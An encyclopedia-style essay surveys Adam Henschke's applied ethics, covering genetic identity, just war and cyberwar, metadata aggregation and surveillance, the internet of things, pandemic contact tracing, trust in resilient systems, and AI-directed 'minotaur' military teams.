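# Adam Henschke on the Ethics of Surveillance, Information and Military AI

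## From genetic information to the ethics of war: Henschke's work up to 2016

Adam Henschke (born 1976) is an applied ethicist who writes on what states, armies, intelligence agencies and companies may do with information and new technology. He took his PhD at the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics (CAPPE) at Charles Sturt University in Australia, with John Weckert as his main supervisor. In *Ethics in an Age of Surveillance* (2017), he writes that the idea behind the thesis, that identity and information may be related, dates to a period of study in Sweden in late 2006. By 2017 he was a lecturer at the National Security College of the Australian National University and a research fellow at Delft University of Technology; an undated profile at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists him in senior posts at both. He is now Assistant Professor and Research Director in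 the Philosophy Section at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. He calls his approach "techno-institutionalist" because it joins the ethics of technology to the ethics of institutions. On this approach, the ethics of a phone-tracking programme depends partly on what the agency running it is for and to whom it answers.

### Some concepts

Much of Henschke's writing concerns information that looks harmless piece by piece. Metadata is data about a communication, such as who called whom and when, rather than its content. A single entry in a phone company's log reveals little, but a year of entries for one phone may show that the owner rings a cancer clinic every second Tuesday and no longer rings a particular friend. Aggregation means combining many individually trivial pieces of data to reveal something about a person. Henschke calls the resulting picture a "virtual identity".

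Dual-use technology is a looser term, because writers use it in two senses. *The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies it to research that should benefit civilians but also has military purposes. Rappert and Selgelid (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, apply it to the knowledge and techniques of modern biology, which can serve good ends or help someone to spread disease. Something can fit one sense but not the other. A field dressing has a military use but is harmless, while a poisoner can use a published laboratory method to do harm without any military involvement.

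Just war theory sets moral conditions for going to war and for conduct within it. Edward Erwin (2017), reviewing the *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War*, which Henschke co-edited, gives the usual division: *jus ad bellum* covers the decision to start a war, *jus in bello* the way armies fight it, and *jus post bellum* the way they end it and help to rebuild afterwards. A war needs a just cause, which in the standard case is defence against armed attack. It must also be a last resort, meaning that alternatives such as negotiation have failed or plainly would fail. Suppose a state meets both conditions and its air force wants to stop production at an enemy arms factory. Necessity rules out bombing if a less harmful measure, such as cutting the power line, would work. Proportionality rules it out if the expected harm to people nearby is excessive for the military gain, and the same test applies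 to the war as a whole. Discrimination requires the pilots to aim at the factory and its guards, and never at the workers' families. Henschke has since helped to adapt this approach to spying, as just intelligence theory.

### Genes, identity and information

Henschke turned to the ethics of war fairly late. *Did you just say what I think you said?* (2010) starts from a practical difficulty in the study of genetic information. This information has spread from medicine into family history, forensics and elsewhere, and experts from many disciplines now study how it affects people's identity. They use the same words but not always for the same concepts, a problem Henschke calls "conceptual misconnection". For example, a geneticist and a lawyer may both understand the word "gene" or "identity" perfectly well but mean different things by it.

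His remedy is to separate the meanings of each term. He distinguishes instrumental, nominal and postgenomic molecular concepts of the gene. In the philosophy of biology, these refer roughly to the gene as a unit for predicting inheritance, as a stretch of DNA that biologists have agreed to call a gene, and as whatever sequences in a living cell work together to make a given product. He also distinguishes four senses of identity. Numeric identity is being the same individual; character identity is being a certain sort of person; group identity is belonging to a people or community; and essentialised identity reduces who someone is to an underlying cause, such as a gene. McGuinness, Koops and Asscher (2010), in *Genetics, information and identity*, the editorial to the journal issue in which the paper appeared, connect numeric identity to the sameness that an outsider can establish, as with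 an identity card, and the other senses to a person's own view of who they are. "Information" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to the source, the message or the receiver.

A forensic scientist who says that identity is in the genes may mean only that a DNA profile can tell one suspect from another, but a newspaper reader may take the statement to mean that genes determine what a person is like. Henschke calls this shift in meaning "concept creep". He treats it as an ethical problem because a claim that is harmless in one setting can do harm in another.

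His example is the "warrior gene", a variant of the gene for monoamine oxidase A (MAOA), an enzyme that breaks down certain chemical messengers in the brain. The slide begins, roughly, when researchers find a correlation between the variant and aggressive behaviour, and find the variant in some population. With no new evidence, someone then treats the variant as the explanation of a particular carrier's violence, which turns a statistical finding into a claim about character, and someone else treats it as the explanation of a whole people. McGuinness and colleagues report that Henschke warns specifically against reducing the Māori population of New Zealand to this genotype.

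This real case only partly fits his diagnosis. According to the Maori Health Review, the researcher Rod Lea said in August 2006 that the variant "goes a long way to explaining some of the problems" Māori have, and the public learned of the research mainly through the media. Henschke emphasizes misunderstandings between specialists and everyone else. But if the press quoted Lea correctly, a specialist had already drawn conclusions about a people from a gene, and clearer definitions would not have prevented that.

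Henschke directly addressed what makes information "personal" only in his 2017 book, in a section headed "What is Personal Information?". The 2010 paper aims instead to clarify terms, but the earlier taxonomy suggests why the question has no quick answer for genes. One saliva sample can identify an individual, support guesses about their temperament or health, and place them in an ancestral group. These kinds of information relate to a person in different ways and raise different objections. Someone might accept the police using the sample for identification but strongly object to an insurer using it for prediction. The sample can also reveal information about relatives who never gave one, as paternity tests show.

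Ruth Wilkinson, in the same journal issue, argued that genetic information is important but not exceptional. Henschke's analysis is consistent with that view, since the problem he describes comes from how people interpret DNA. McGuinness and colleagues remark that Wilkinson's call for lawmakers to address genetic information directly would apply equally to location data, telecommunications data and computer-generated group profiles. Henschke's later work on surveillance concerned data of this kind.

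The confusion he described has persisted. Goekoop, van El and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic scoping review of the concept of 'genetic identity'*, point out that European Union law prohibits clinical trials that modify a person's germ-line "genetic identity" but does not define the phrase. They found 616 academic articles that use it. Liaw (2024), in *An analysis of different concepts of "identity"*, still finds the debate on heritable genome editing confusing at times because it lacks an inclusive analysis of the different concepts of identity.

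Findings that are harmless in the laboratory but harmful outside it are closely related to dual-use research, and both raise the question of who is responsible for foreseeable misuse. Henschke seems to have written nothing devoted to that question. His own summary of his publications at the University of Twente covers topics from military ethics and surveillance to the care of enhanced veterans and the internet of things, but not dual-use science. The 2010 paper gives some support to a modest duty for researchers to make clear which concept of gene or identity they are using when they speak to outsiders. It does not divide responsibility between the scientist, the laboratory and the funder.

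### The Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War

Henschke was a researcher at CAPPE when he moved into military ethics as an editor. In the *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War*, Allhoff, Evans and Henschke (2013) set out to examine four things central to modern just war theory: the rules for starting a war, the rules for fighting one, the state as the party at war, and the soldier. An abstract for what appears to be the same book, under the working title *Not Just Wars*, gives the method as reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. The contributors were to apply just war theory to modern warfare and ask how the facts of modern warfare should change the theory.

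Their answers vary. Jeff McMahan holds soldiers responsible for finding out whether their war is just, against the older view that they are responsible only for how they fight. Richard Werner uses psychological research on bias to argue that most justifications of war are collective self-deception, while Jeff Whitman defends the traditional criteria, arguing that they limit suffering. Anne Schwenkenbecher considers how non-state groups might have the authority to use force. The chapters on technology include Malcolm Dando's on attempts to regulate dual-use research and Heather Roff's on lethal autonomous robots. Henschke co-wrote the introduction with Fritz Allhoff and Nicholas Evans, but wrote none of the 29 chapters. Erwin judged that the editors did not bias the book for or against just war theory.

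Jonathan Parry (2015), reviewing the *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War*, welcomed the range of topics, some of which he had not seen treated at length before, but was less happy with the arguments. Jason Blahuta, for instance, claims that civilians may become legitimate targets by benefiting from injustice, even if they contribute nothing to it. Parry notes that this seems to permit killing a hit man's child to protect the hit man's future victims, since the child lives off the earnings, and that Blahuta gives the claim barely a page and a half. He also complains that several contributors work through a checklist, applying general principles to cases. This complaint is more serious than it may look, because according to the working abstract, the cases were also meant to inform the principles.

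### Binary Bullets

Allhoff, Henschke and Strawser (2016), in *Binary Bullets*, narrowed the enquiry to conflict through computer networks. They ask whether an aggressive act there can be an act of war, which rules would then govern it, how to judge a state's cyberattack on a private company, and how far the traditional ethics of war applies to events that do not directly injure anyone. Henschke was again an editor and did not contribute a chapter. He had, however, written an article on cyberwar with Patrick Lin in 2014, about how a company such as Facebook could accidentally turn its engineers into targets. Their worry concerns the principle of discrimination, because civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack.

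Reviewing *Binary Bullets* for the Royal Air Force's journal, Eoin Sands argues that cyberattacks had fallen into a gap in just war theory, along with economic sanctions and embargoes, because they had not yet caused death or destruction on a large scale. The contributors keep returning to the same few cases, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the flood of traffic that hit Estonian networks after a Russian war memorial was moved.

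The conditions are hard to apply to the Estonian case. No soldier crossed the border and no building fell, so it is doubtful that Estonia had suffered an armed attack, and without one it had no just cause of the standard kind. Even with a just cause, it could not be sure whom to fight, since cyberattacks are hard to trace. Last resort is also unclear, because a cyberattack might be the start of a war or one of the milder measures that a state ought to try before war. Proportionality requires comparing lost services with lost lives, and there is no agreed scale for doing so. Discrimination, as soldiers usually learn it, protects civilians from death and injury, but it is unclear whether it also protects them from losing access to their bank.

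The contributors disagree about how to close the gap. According to Saba Bazargan-Forward's review of *Binary Bullets*, George Lucas treats a cyberattack as equivalent to armed force whenever it does the damage that a conventional attack would do. Randall Dipert likewise thinks that just war theory applies only when a cyberattack does that much damage, and adds that malware is software, that software is like an idea, and that ideas are not literally weapons. Bazargan-Forward replies that forcing an idea into someone's head is brainwashing, which is surely an attack. This reply answers Dipert's point about software, but it does not show that such an attack is enough to justify a war.

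David Whetham prefers to broaden the concept of war. He argues that some cyberattacks serve the same purpose as the medieval *chevauchée*, a mounted raid meant to plunder the countryside and show the population that its ruler could not protect it. Seumas Miller instead classes many cyberattacks between states as covert political action, a "dirty hands" matter in which a government infringes a right to avert something sufficiently worse. On Whetham's view, the Estonian attack could count as an act within war, subject to the usual restraints. Miller's view would allow a government, in some circumstances, to justify such an attack on grounds other than defence, including that the adversary had done the same.

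In laboratory experiments, Daphna Canetti, Michael Gross and Israel Waismel-Manor exposed people to simulated cyberattacks and found that these caused significant anxiety and affected political thinking. They conclude that cyberterrorism violates noncombatant immunity even when it hurts nobody physically. Bazargan-Forward accepts that the harm is real but questions the conclusion, arguing that citizens who support an unjust war through their taxes and work may be liable to distress, even if not to death, when causing that distress is the only way to save lives. Bazargan-Forward would still keep such attacks illegal, because states would abuse the permission. How much distress civilians may have to bear is a moral question that the experiments cannot settle.

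Sands thinks the sharpest disagreement in the book is between Ryan Jenkins and Roff. Jenkins thinks cyberwar could be morally preferable to conventional war because it can spare bystanders, while Roff finds perfidy in it, the abuse of a protected status, as when a soldier pretends to be a civilian in order to kill. But on Bazargan-Forward's reading, Roff condemns only attacks that exploit trust in such a status to kill, injure or capture. Jenkins's case is strongest for attacks that do none of these, so the two may be closer than they look. Bazargan-Forward has a better objection to Jenkins. If cyberattacks satisfy proportionality and necessity more easily, states may permissibly launch more of them, and each carries some risk that the victim will respond with bombs.

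Michael Skerker's chapter is the closest to Henschke's own interests. He examines the programmes that Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013, in which agencies analysed metadata and searched communications for keywords. Skerker argues that both kinds of programme could meet a standard that balances state coercion against respect for people's autonomy. But a government that uses them on foreigners, he says, has no basis for complaint when foreign governments do the same to its own citizens.

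## Surveillance and personal information, 2017 to 2023

In *Ethics in an Age of Surveillance* (2017), Henschke argues that aggregating records can wrong people even when each record is trivial. He is responding to a common defence of mass surveillance by defenders of the intelligence agencies, who say that collecting metadata invades privacy minimally or not at all, yet is crucial for mapping terrorist networks.

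In *The Internet of Things*, Allhoff and Henschke (2018) retell the story of how the American retail chain Target inferred from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant. Its analysts had noticed, for example, that women on its baby registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Target mailed advertisements for baby goods to the home of the customer, who was still at school, and her family learned of the pregnancy from them.

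### The argument of the book

With the Target customer as the example, the argument goes roughly like this.

1. Each record is innocuous on its own. A cashier who sees a bottle of lotion learns nothing worth hiding. Simple ethical theories therefore find little to object to. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, sees no significant harm in any one record, and Henschke thinks that simple appeals to autonomy fail too.

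2. Privacy is several things. Henschke rejects theories with a single concept of privacy as "unable to recognise the moral weight of innocuous personal information". He draws instead on Daniel Solove, who treats privacy as a family of related problems, on Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, and on Jeroen van den Hoven, who asks which wrongs data protection should prevent. On Nissenbaum's test, the cashier may see the lotion, but a mailing that reveals a pregnancy to the customer's parents breaks the norms of shopping.

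3. Labour does not settle who owns data. John Locke held that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Henschke objects that Locke gives no clear reason why being the first to take hold of something should secure a lasting claim when the thing is data. The customer did no obvious work on the purchase log. If work did confer ownership, Target's statisticians would seem to have the better claim.

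4. People can have a property claim to information about themselves all the same. Hegel's main account of property also starts from first possession, but Henschke takes up something closer to an afterthought in Hegel, that nobody should lack the opportunity to possess what they need to become an individual. Deciding who learns of her pregnancy, and when, is plausibly part of how the customer runs her own life. That would give her a claim even though she did not produce the record.

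5. Information is more than a heap of data. Henschke combines neuroscience with the work of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher for whom data become information when they are well formed and meaningful. If records stayed separate, the defence of metadata would succeed. But analysts put them together. An entry for lotion means only that someone bought lotion, while the same entry beside zinc and calcium, read against the baby registry, means something new.

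6. Aggregation produces a virtual identity, and this is where the moral weight enters. A virtual identity can be highly personal even though no record in it was. Henschke adds that identity and information shape each other, using the case of people who watch CCTV screens. An operator who takes someone for a thief, for instance, will read that person's movements differently. Likewise, once Target has classed the customer as pregnant, her next bag of cotton balls looks like confirmation.

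7. The use of a virtual identity can harm the person it came from. It can violate her privacy, misuse what is hers and alter her chances in life without her knowledge or control. Henschke also thinks people have a claim to basic recognition. He takes this from Stephen Darwall, who separates the respect due to anyone as a person from the respect that people earn. A company that treats a pregnant teenager purely as a sales lead arguably fails to show her the first kind.

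Henschke does not call for a ban on surveillance. He titles a section of the last chapter "Surveillance Is Good", and his practical proposals include value-sensitive design, which means building moral values into a technology from the start.

Strong evidence contradicts the claim that metadata is innocuous. Allhoff and Henschke cite the case of David Petraeus, who had an affair with his biographer, Paula Broadwell, while he was director of the Central Intelligence Agency. The two left each other messages as unsent drafts in a shared email account, which creates less data than sending them. Investigators still identified Broadwell by matching network addresses and times to the hotels where she had stayed. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had used phone-tower records to place a suspect at the scene of several robberies, and the US Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant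 to do so.

The idea of a virtual identity also accounts for the harm done by mistaken inferences. If the Target customer had not been pregnant, the mailing would have revealed no secret but could still have caused the same row at home. A theory concerned only with the exposure of private facts would miss that harm. The argument works less well when an inference depends on other people's data. The customer's purchases were revealing only because other women had joined the baby registry and so supplied the pattern. A theory of individuals' claims over information about themselves offers little guidance on whether Target's analysts should have been free to learn that pattern.

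### Macnish's review

Kevin Macnish (2018), in *Ethics & International Affairs*, called the book the first serious, full-length philosophical examination of surveillance, but complained that Henschke ignores much of the earlier work. Scholars in surveillance studies, a field with a largely social-scientific readership, more often call the virtual identity a "data double". Henschke does not discuss Eric Stoddart, Gary Marx or David Lyon, who had all written on the ethics of surveillance. He treats surveillance as a means of investigation and leaves out Michel Foucault's and Gilles Deleuze's accounts of it as a means of control. Macnish also thought the harms in the last part of the book were not particularly novel, and wanted a more critical treatment of Solove, Nissenbaum and van den Hoven.

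Macnish's point about terminology matters least, and he himself calls it relatively minor. The harms may be old, but the book sets out to explain why people should take them seriously even when they arise from trivial acts, and that explanation can still be new. The omission of control is harder to excuse. Foucault argued that people who know someone may be watching begin to police themselves. A woman who stops phoning a clinic because she fears what the records might show has lost something, even if nobody ever builds a profile of her. Henschke's argument does not cover her case, because it locates the harm in the use of a virtual identity and nobody has created one for her.

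In his later work, Henschke answers some of these complaints. In 2017 he and Scott Robbins published an article in *Surveillance & Society* on bulk data and authoritarianism. Henschke and Kamphorst (2022) presented *Public Health Measures and the Rise of Incidental Surveillance* at a conference of the Surveillance Studies Network. The published version uses Lyon's definition of surveillance.

Macnish was an assistant professor at Twente when he wrote the review, and Henschke later joined the same university. They later co-edited *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency* (Macnish and Henschke, 2023), by which time Macnish had left for a consultancy. They still disagreed about privacy. Macnish holds that seizing control of someone's information is harmful but may not violate their privacy, and Henschke says in his chapter that he does not share this view.

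### The Internet of Things

The Internet of Things extends data collection from phones and shops to household objects. It consists of devices with sensors, processors and actuators (parts that move or change something in the physical world). A smart lock, for example, detects its owner's phone and opens the door.

Henschke (2017), in *The internet of things and dual layers of ethical concern*, compares the internet of things to a massively distributed set of robots and divides its ethics into a physical layer and an informational layer. The main concern in the physical layer is safety. A smart lock, for example, must not trap anyone in a fire. In the informational layer, the main concern is control over information, since anyone who sees a log of when the door opens can also tell when the house is empty.

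The two layers can conflict. Allhoff and Henschke point out that a manufacturer with remote access to a device can repair a dangerous fault, but a hacker can exploit the same access. Restricting access keeps the hacker out but may leave the fault in place. A rule of "safety first" does not resolve the conflict, because either choice carries a safety risk. Henschke treats this as a problem of moral pluralism, in which several values matter and none always takes priority. He concludes that designers, policymakers and users have to attend to both layers and may have to put one ahead of the other. Allhoff and Henschke's examples suggest that the order depends on the device. A smart blender needs to protect users from its blades, while a smart sex toy needs tighter limits than a blender on what it transmits to the manufacturer.

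That second example comes from a 2016 lawsuit, in which an American woman sued the maker of a connected sex toy after learning that the company was collecting users' preferred settings and times of use, along with registered owners' email addresses. Allhoff and Henschke use the case to discuss informed consent, a standard they take from medicine. It requires people to understand what they are agreeing to, but not to have expert knowledge. A patient, for example, should know that a drug may cause nausea but need not understand why. Software licence agreements rarely meet this standard. They are too long for most people to read and too generic to cover a particular user's situation, and a customer with a question has nobody to ask before clicking "accept".

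Their discussion of privacy applies the book's argument to the home. If a coffee machine that normally runs once on a Friday morning runs twice, and the smart shower is also used more than usual, the resident has probably had a guest overnight. Clearer licence agreements would not solve this problem, because someone can knowingly agree to a coffee machine recording when it runs without knowing what those times will reveal when combined with data from the shower.

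Poor security makes these problems worse. Many devices keep a factory password that anyone can find online, partly because better protection costs money. In 2016 attackers used video recorders and smart refrigerators to take down the website of the security expert Brian Krebs and internet services on the US east coast. The fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise that showed soldiers' jogging routes and the busiest buildings on military bases. This is another example of aggregation, because no single run revealed much. Allhoff and Henschke want governments to set minimum security standards, as they do for cars and toys, but strict security can stop devices from different makers working together, which defeats much of the purpose of connecting them. Liability is also hard to divide when, for example, one driver has neglected to update a smart car's software and another has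 run a red light.

The last topic they discuss is trust, which they connect with decision-making by the devices. They warn that weak security undermines trust. Henschke has also written separately about trust as a value for designers to build in.

### When only machines handle the data

In the cases so far, one person eventually learns something about another, but people never see much of the data from connected devices. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, uses American counterterrorism as a case study to examine the argument that data mining does not invade privacy because only machines have access to the data.

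Henschke (2020), in *Privacy, the internet of things and state surveillance*, accepts part of this argument. He considers "inhuman" systems, which handle personal information and affect people's lives without a human operator coming into direct contact with that information. For example, government software might read a household's electricity use and door records, infer that a second adult has moved in, and cut the resident's benefits without any official looking at the records. Henschke argues that such a system does not necessarily violate interpersonal privacy, the kind that holds between one person and another, but that it may violate privacy in a political sense if it is part of a state surveillance programme.

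In an article that helps to explain the political sense, Henschke and Robbins warn of an "informational deficit", in which a state knows far more about its citizens than they know about it. Software can widen that gap even if no one reads the files. Henschke values privacy partly as a protection against government overreach.

The best objection is that this is a problem of power rather than privacy. The resident who loses benefits has suffered from an unaccountable decision, and it is not obvious what the word "privacy" adds. Macnish's view also suggests this. The distinction matters in practice because audits and a right of appeal might solve a problem of power while the state went on collecting data, whereas solving a problem of privacy may require the state to collect less.

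Henschke could reply that protection has to begin with collection, because a later government might drop the audits and let officials read everything already on file. This is a good reason to limit collection, but it depends on what people might do with the data later, so it does not show that handling by machines is itself a violation.

### Contact tracing

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments introduced contact-tracing apps, which alert users who may have been near an infected person. In their introduction to the 2023 book, Macnish and Henschke report an early estimate that such an app would need 60 per cent of the population to adopt it to succeed. Liberal democracies had stressed that the apps were voluntary. If too few people joined, a government could abandon the app, force people to use it, or keep monitoring a virtuous minority to no purpose.

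The last option is less hopeless than they suggest. An app detects a contact only when both people use it. If people mix at random, 60 per cent adoption covers about 36 per cent of encounters, and 30 per cent adoption covers about 9 per cent. Low adoption therefore weakens the case for an app because the benefit falls steeply, but there is no threshold at which the benefit vanishes.

Australia launched its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, in late April 2020, near the end of its first wave of infections, so the app's first real test came later, in the state of Victoria. Lodders and Paterson (2020) concluded in *Opt-in didn't work for digital contact tracing in Australia* that the voluntary approach had failed, but that this did not yet justify enrolling everyone who did not opt out.

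Tom Sorell, a contributor to Macnish and Henschke's book, argues that pandemic surveillance differs morally from intelligence agencies' bulk data collection because it is backed by epidemiology and may save many more lives, although its justification depends on accurate and timely testing. In his own chapter, Henschke worries more about what happens afterwards. He thinks the emergency could justify measures that would normally be unacceptable. Israel's security service used phone technology built for counterterrorism to track people who might be infectious, and South Korea published information about such people's movements. But the justification lasts only as long as the threat, so he wants governments and the public to regard these measures as "justifiable but abnormal".

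The label matters to him because ethical and social norms can diverge. An ethical justification may lapse as soon as the emergency ends, while people's habits change slowly. People notice lockdowns and protest against them, but phone tracking is nearly invisible, so it may continue because nobody objects. Henschke describes two ways surveillance can spread. In "function creep", a technology acquires new uses, as when American police forces began using footage from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. In what he calls "user creep", new people gain access to the same information.

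Henschke proposes writing emergency laws that lapse by default and checking afterwards whether each measure worked. A measure that could have helped may have been justifiable, but it was not justified if it did not help in practice. This distinction is sensible and gives officials something definite to investigate. His claim about habits also needs evidence, since he does not show that people became more tolerant of surveillance after the pandemic than before it.

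### Incidental surveillance

Kamphorst and Henschke (2023), in *Public health measures and the rise of incidental surveillance*, turn from governments to companies. They define incidental surveillance as surveillance that changed because of the pandemic but was not aimed at the disease. Lockdowns moved work, lessons and medical appointments online, where the companies running the services could observe far more of people's lives. Microsoft Teams grew from an estimated 20 million users in 2019 to 250 million by July 2021, and Microsoft offered employers reports on how individual workers used Office 365. Universities had students scan their rooms with a webcam before exams so that a private company's algorithm could look for cheating.

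Kamphorst and Henschke argue that this gave companies informational power, the ability to use, share, withhold or manipulate information to bring about or prevent an outcome. An employer with detailed activity reports could use them to press staff to work longer hours or to identify who was overburdened.

Kamphorst and Henschke argue that public health does not justify this surveillance. A health agency may need to know where an infected person has been, but that gives a streaming company no reason to study what that person watches. Consent is a doubtful justification when people must stay at home and still work and teach their children. Governments could not claim the surveillance was necessary, since they could have paid organisations to use non-commercial tools or supported a non-profit platform. Kamphorst and Henschke concede that this would have been difficult. They do not accuse the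 companies of misusing their position, and they allow that someone might find a good justification for the surveillance.

They base their proposal on a comparison between companies and public bodies. Australia barred the police from using check-in data for purposes unrelated to COVID-19, and the Netherlands drafted a temporary law to limit what its contact-tracing app could collect. Companies that gained data incidentally faced few comparable changes, even though society had come to depend on them much as it depends on water and power suppliers. Kamphorst and Henschke conclude that companies providing essential services should meet the same standards of oversight and accountability as government agencies that carry out surveillance. Oversight means that someone can review what a company does. Accountability also requires the company to justify its conduct to a body that can impose consequences.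 Among other measures, they suggest that companies ask anyone who signed up during a lockdown to confirm their consent once it ends.

The comparison is convincing for a video service that a school requires, because pupils cannot leave it without missing lessons. It is weaker for streaming and games. Kamphorst and Henschke note that access to entertainment may be a human right, but a subscriber can cancel a film service after a lockdown and lose little. States, unlike companies, can also arrest people based on what they learn, which is a reason to hold state surveillance to a stricter standard. Kamphorst and Henschke leave open which companies count as essential, so the reach of their proposal is largely unsettled.

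## Trust, autonomous weapons and enhanced soldiers, 2016 to 2026

In *Cybersecurity, trustworthiness and resilient systems* (2016), Henschke and Shannon Brandt Ford, a former analyst at the Australian defence department, argue that trust should guide national cybersecurity policy. They mean the kind of trust a pupil has to place in strangers when her school requires a video service and she cannot inspect what the company does with the recordings. No network is safe from intrusion, since one forgetful or disgruntled employee can undo good technical defences. A government therefore also needs resilient systems, which can survive a serious failure. Henschke and Ford measure resilience by whether people go on using a system after an attack, which they think depends partly on whether users believe the system is trustworthy.

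Henschke and Ford distinguish three concepts of trust. Reliance applies to objects, such as a pen used for writing. Strategic trust is a prediction that a friend who has kept past promises will keep this one. Moral trust, which they take from the political scientist Eric Uslaner, concerns the friend's character and motives. It explains why someone can fully expect a friend to break a promise and still feel betrayed. Engineers who speak of "trusted" systems usually mean reliance. Henschke and Ford reply that a component can work perfectly while its operator's interests oppose the user's. A messaging service, for example, might deliver every message intact while its owner sells the contents.

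Henschke and Ford's cases show trust failing between different parties. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, also gave the operators false readings. According to Thomas Rid, its makers wanted the engineers to doubt both their machines and themselves. In 2015 hackers published the user data of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people who already had partners. The breach ended users' trust in the site and their partners' trust in them. Edward Snowden's disclosures damaged trust between citizens and governments, and Henschke and Ford warn that such damage can spread. After Pakistanis learned that American intelligence had used a vaccination programme to gather information on Osama bin Laden's compound, fewer of them took part in polio vaccination.

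Henschke and Ford want policymakers to map these relations before an attack by identifying who depends on whom, recording what each party trusts the other to do, and estimating the damage if that trust fails. Policymakers need the map because a repair has to address the relation that broke. The map may also reveal conflicts. Anonymity, for instance, protects users from exposure but prevents them from building the kind of reputation that eBay's buyers and sellers depend on.

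The cases show that technical reliability is not enough, but they do not all involve moral trust. The Iranian engineers, for example, had reason to doubt their colleagues' competence without suspecting anyone's motives. Uslaner's concept is also an awkward fit, because he describes moral trust as a commandment to treat people as trustworthy even if they turn out not to be. Such trust should survive a scandal, but Henschke and Ford are worried about trust that scandals destroy. Their measure of resilience also has a problem, because people may keep using a system they ought to abandon; Ashley Madison, for example, stayed in business after the hack.

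### Driverless cars

Henschke (2019), in *Trust and resilient autonomous driving systems*, extends the argument to driverless vehicles and distinguishes more kinds of trust. A woman taking her first ride in a driverless taxi relies on the brakes to work and expects the car to behave predictably, for instance by stopping at every red light. Henschke thinks that writing on trust in such cars has concentrated on these two kinds of trust and neglected the rest. Trust in goodwill is her belief that the other party means her well. A car has no goodwill, but its maker may, and passengers may treat the car as if it made decisions. Affective trust is a feeling, such as being at ease in the back seat. Public trust, as Henschke uses the term, is an individual's confidence in the public system around the car, including its laws and regulators.

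For this reason, trust applies to the whole driving system. After Uber's fatal test-car crash in Arizona in March 2018, for example, American accident investigators blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's management of risk and the state's weak oversight. Better sensors would not have fixed those last two faults.

Henschke concludes that a fatal crash should lead to repair and not to a ban on all autonomous vehicles. Any such system carries some risk, so a society that will tolerate no deaths cannot have one. A resilient system survives such a tragedy and improves because of it, which requires oversight and a design process that takes trust into account from the start. This is a reasonable argument against panic, but it leaves open how bad a record would justify a ban. A very trusting public may also let a company carry on without repairing anything.

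A recent case partly tests Henschke's approach, though he did not apply it to this case himself. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Fortune reported that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. The company continued to carry passengers on city streets. Restricting the cars only on the roads where they failed is close to what Henschke recommends, but the system will be resilient in his sense only if the cars perform better when they return to freeways.

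### Soldiers under machine command

Henschke has written little about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Heather Roff wrote a chapter for the 2013 handbook he co-edited on responsibility and liability when lethal autonomous robots kill. Roff argues that responsibility is hard to assign because the commander does not choose the particular victim, the programmers know nothing about the particular battle, and punishing a machine makes no sense. In a 2014 article, Roff also questioned whether machines could make the strategic judgements needed to choose a target. A United Nations group of government experts was due to report to a review conference in November 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement on such weapons.

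Henschke's main work on military AI concerns machines that direct their own side's soldiers. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow and Henschke respond to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who expects humans to lead teams of machines. Scharre compares such a team to a centaur, which has a human head on a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke think AI will often be in charge, so they compare the team to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

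The argument starts from the state of engineering in 2023, when AI was better at planning and recognising patterns than robots were at handling objects or crossing rough ground. Amazon's warehouses already worked like minotaurs, with software deciding what to fetch and people fetching it. Armed forces likewise need people to load guns, clear buildings and service ships' engines, while software can find and rank targets by combining information from drones, satellites and intercepted signals. Sparrow and Henschke think the success of aerial drones has hidden this gap between AI and robotics, because these drones do not have to climb stairs or pick anything up.

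An army could hand over command to machines without deciding to. The US Army, for example, was looking for an AI "battlefield assistant" to work with a soldier's headset. People tend to trust generally reliable machines too much, which is known as automation bias. Soldiers may also endanger their comrades by overruling an assistant that has a wider view of the battle, so they gradually come to treat its advice as an order. Scharre's model example of a centaur is a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells once an operator approves. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is really a minotaur, with the machine in charge, because the operator is unlikely to refuse.

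Sparrow and Henschke find the moral case for minotaurs strong. Such teams might kill fewer of their own side by mistake, expose soldiers to less danger and win more battles, which matters morally if the cause is just. One objection draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as tools. Another draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which people are unfree if someone else holds arbitrary power over them, and a machine cannot exchange reasons. Sparrow and Henschke see merit in both objections but reply that human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes and that soldiers agree to this when they enlist. They expect the law to assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command.

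They also argue that if it is wrong for machines to tell people what to do, it is hard to see how machines could permissibly kill people. This does not quite follow, because the republican objection concerns a standing relationship in which soldiers have to obey, and enemy sailors have no such relationship with the weapon that attacks their ship. Someone could therefore reject machine command and still accept some autonomous weapons. The Kantian objection applies more easily to autonomous weapons, since a machine shows no more respect for the people it shoots than for the people it commands.

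Henschke's own views are clearer in interviews. In a podcast with Sparrow about the article, Henschke argues that machine command could reduce military mistakes. He also worries that soldiers would become fodder, and thinks the same problem probably affects centaur teams. Because moral responsibility would shift, he wants special training for both the soldiers and the people who decide to put them under a machine. In another podcast, *The Ethics of Trusting AI*, Pfaff and Henschke (2023) discuss who is responsible when something goes wrong.

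In the 2024 podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss legitimacy. Henschke suggests that civilians would deeply distrust an invading force if they believed that AI made its strategic decisions, even if the force was on a humanitarian mission and obeyed the laws of war. He allows that the distrust might fade as people get used to AI. Sparrow is less certain, because better targeting might win people over by killing fewer civilians. None of them cites evidence from a population in that position.

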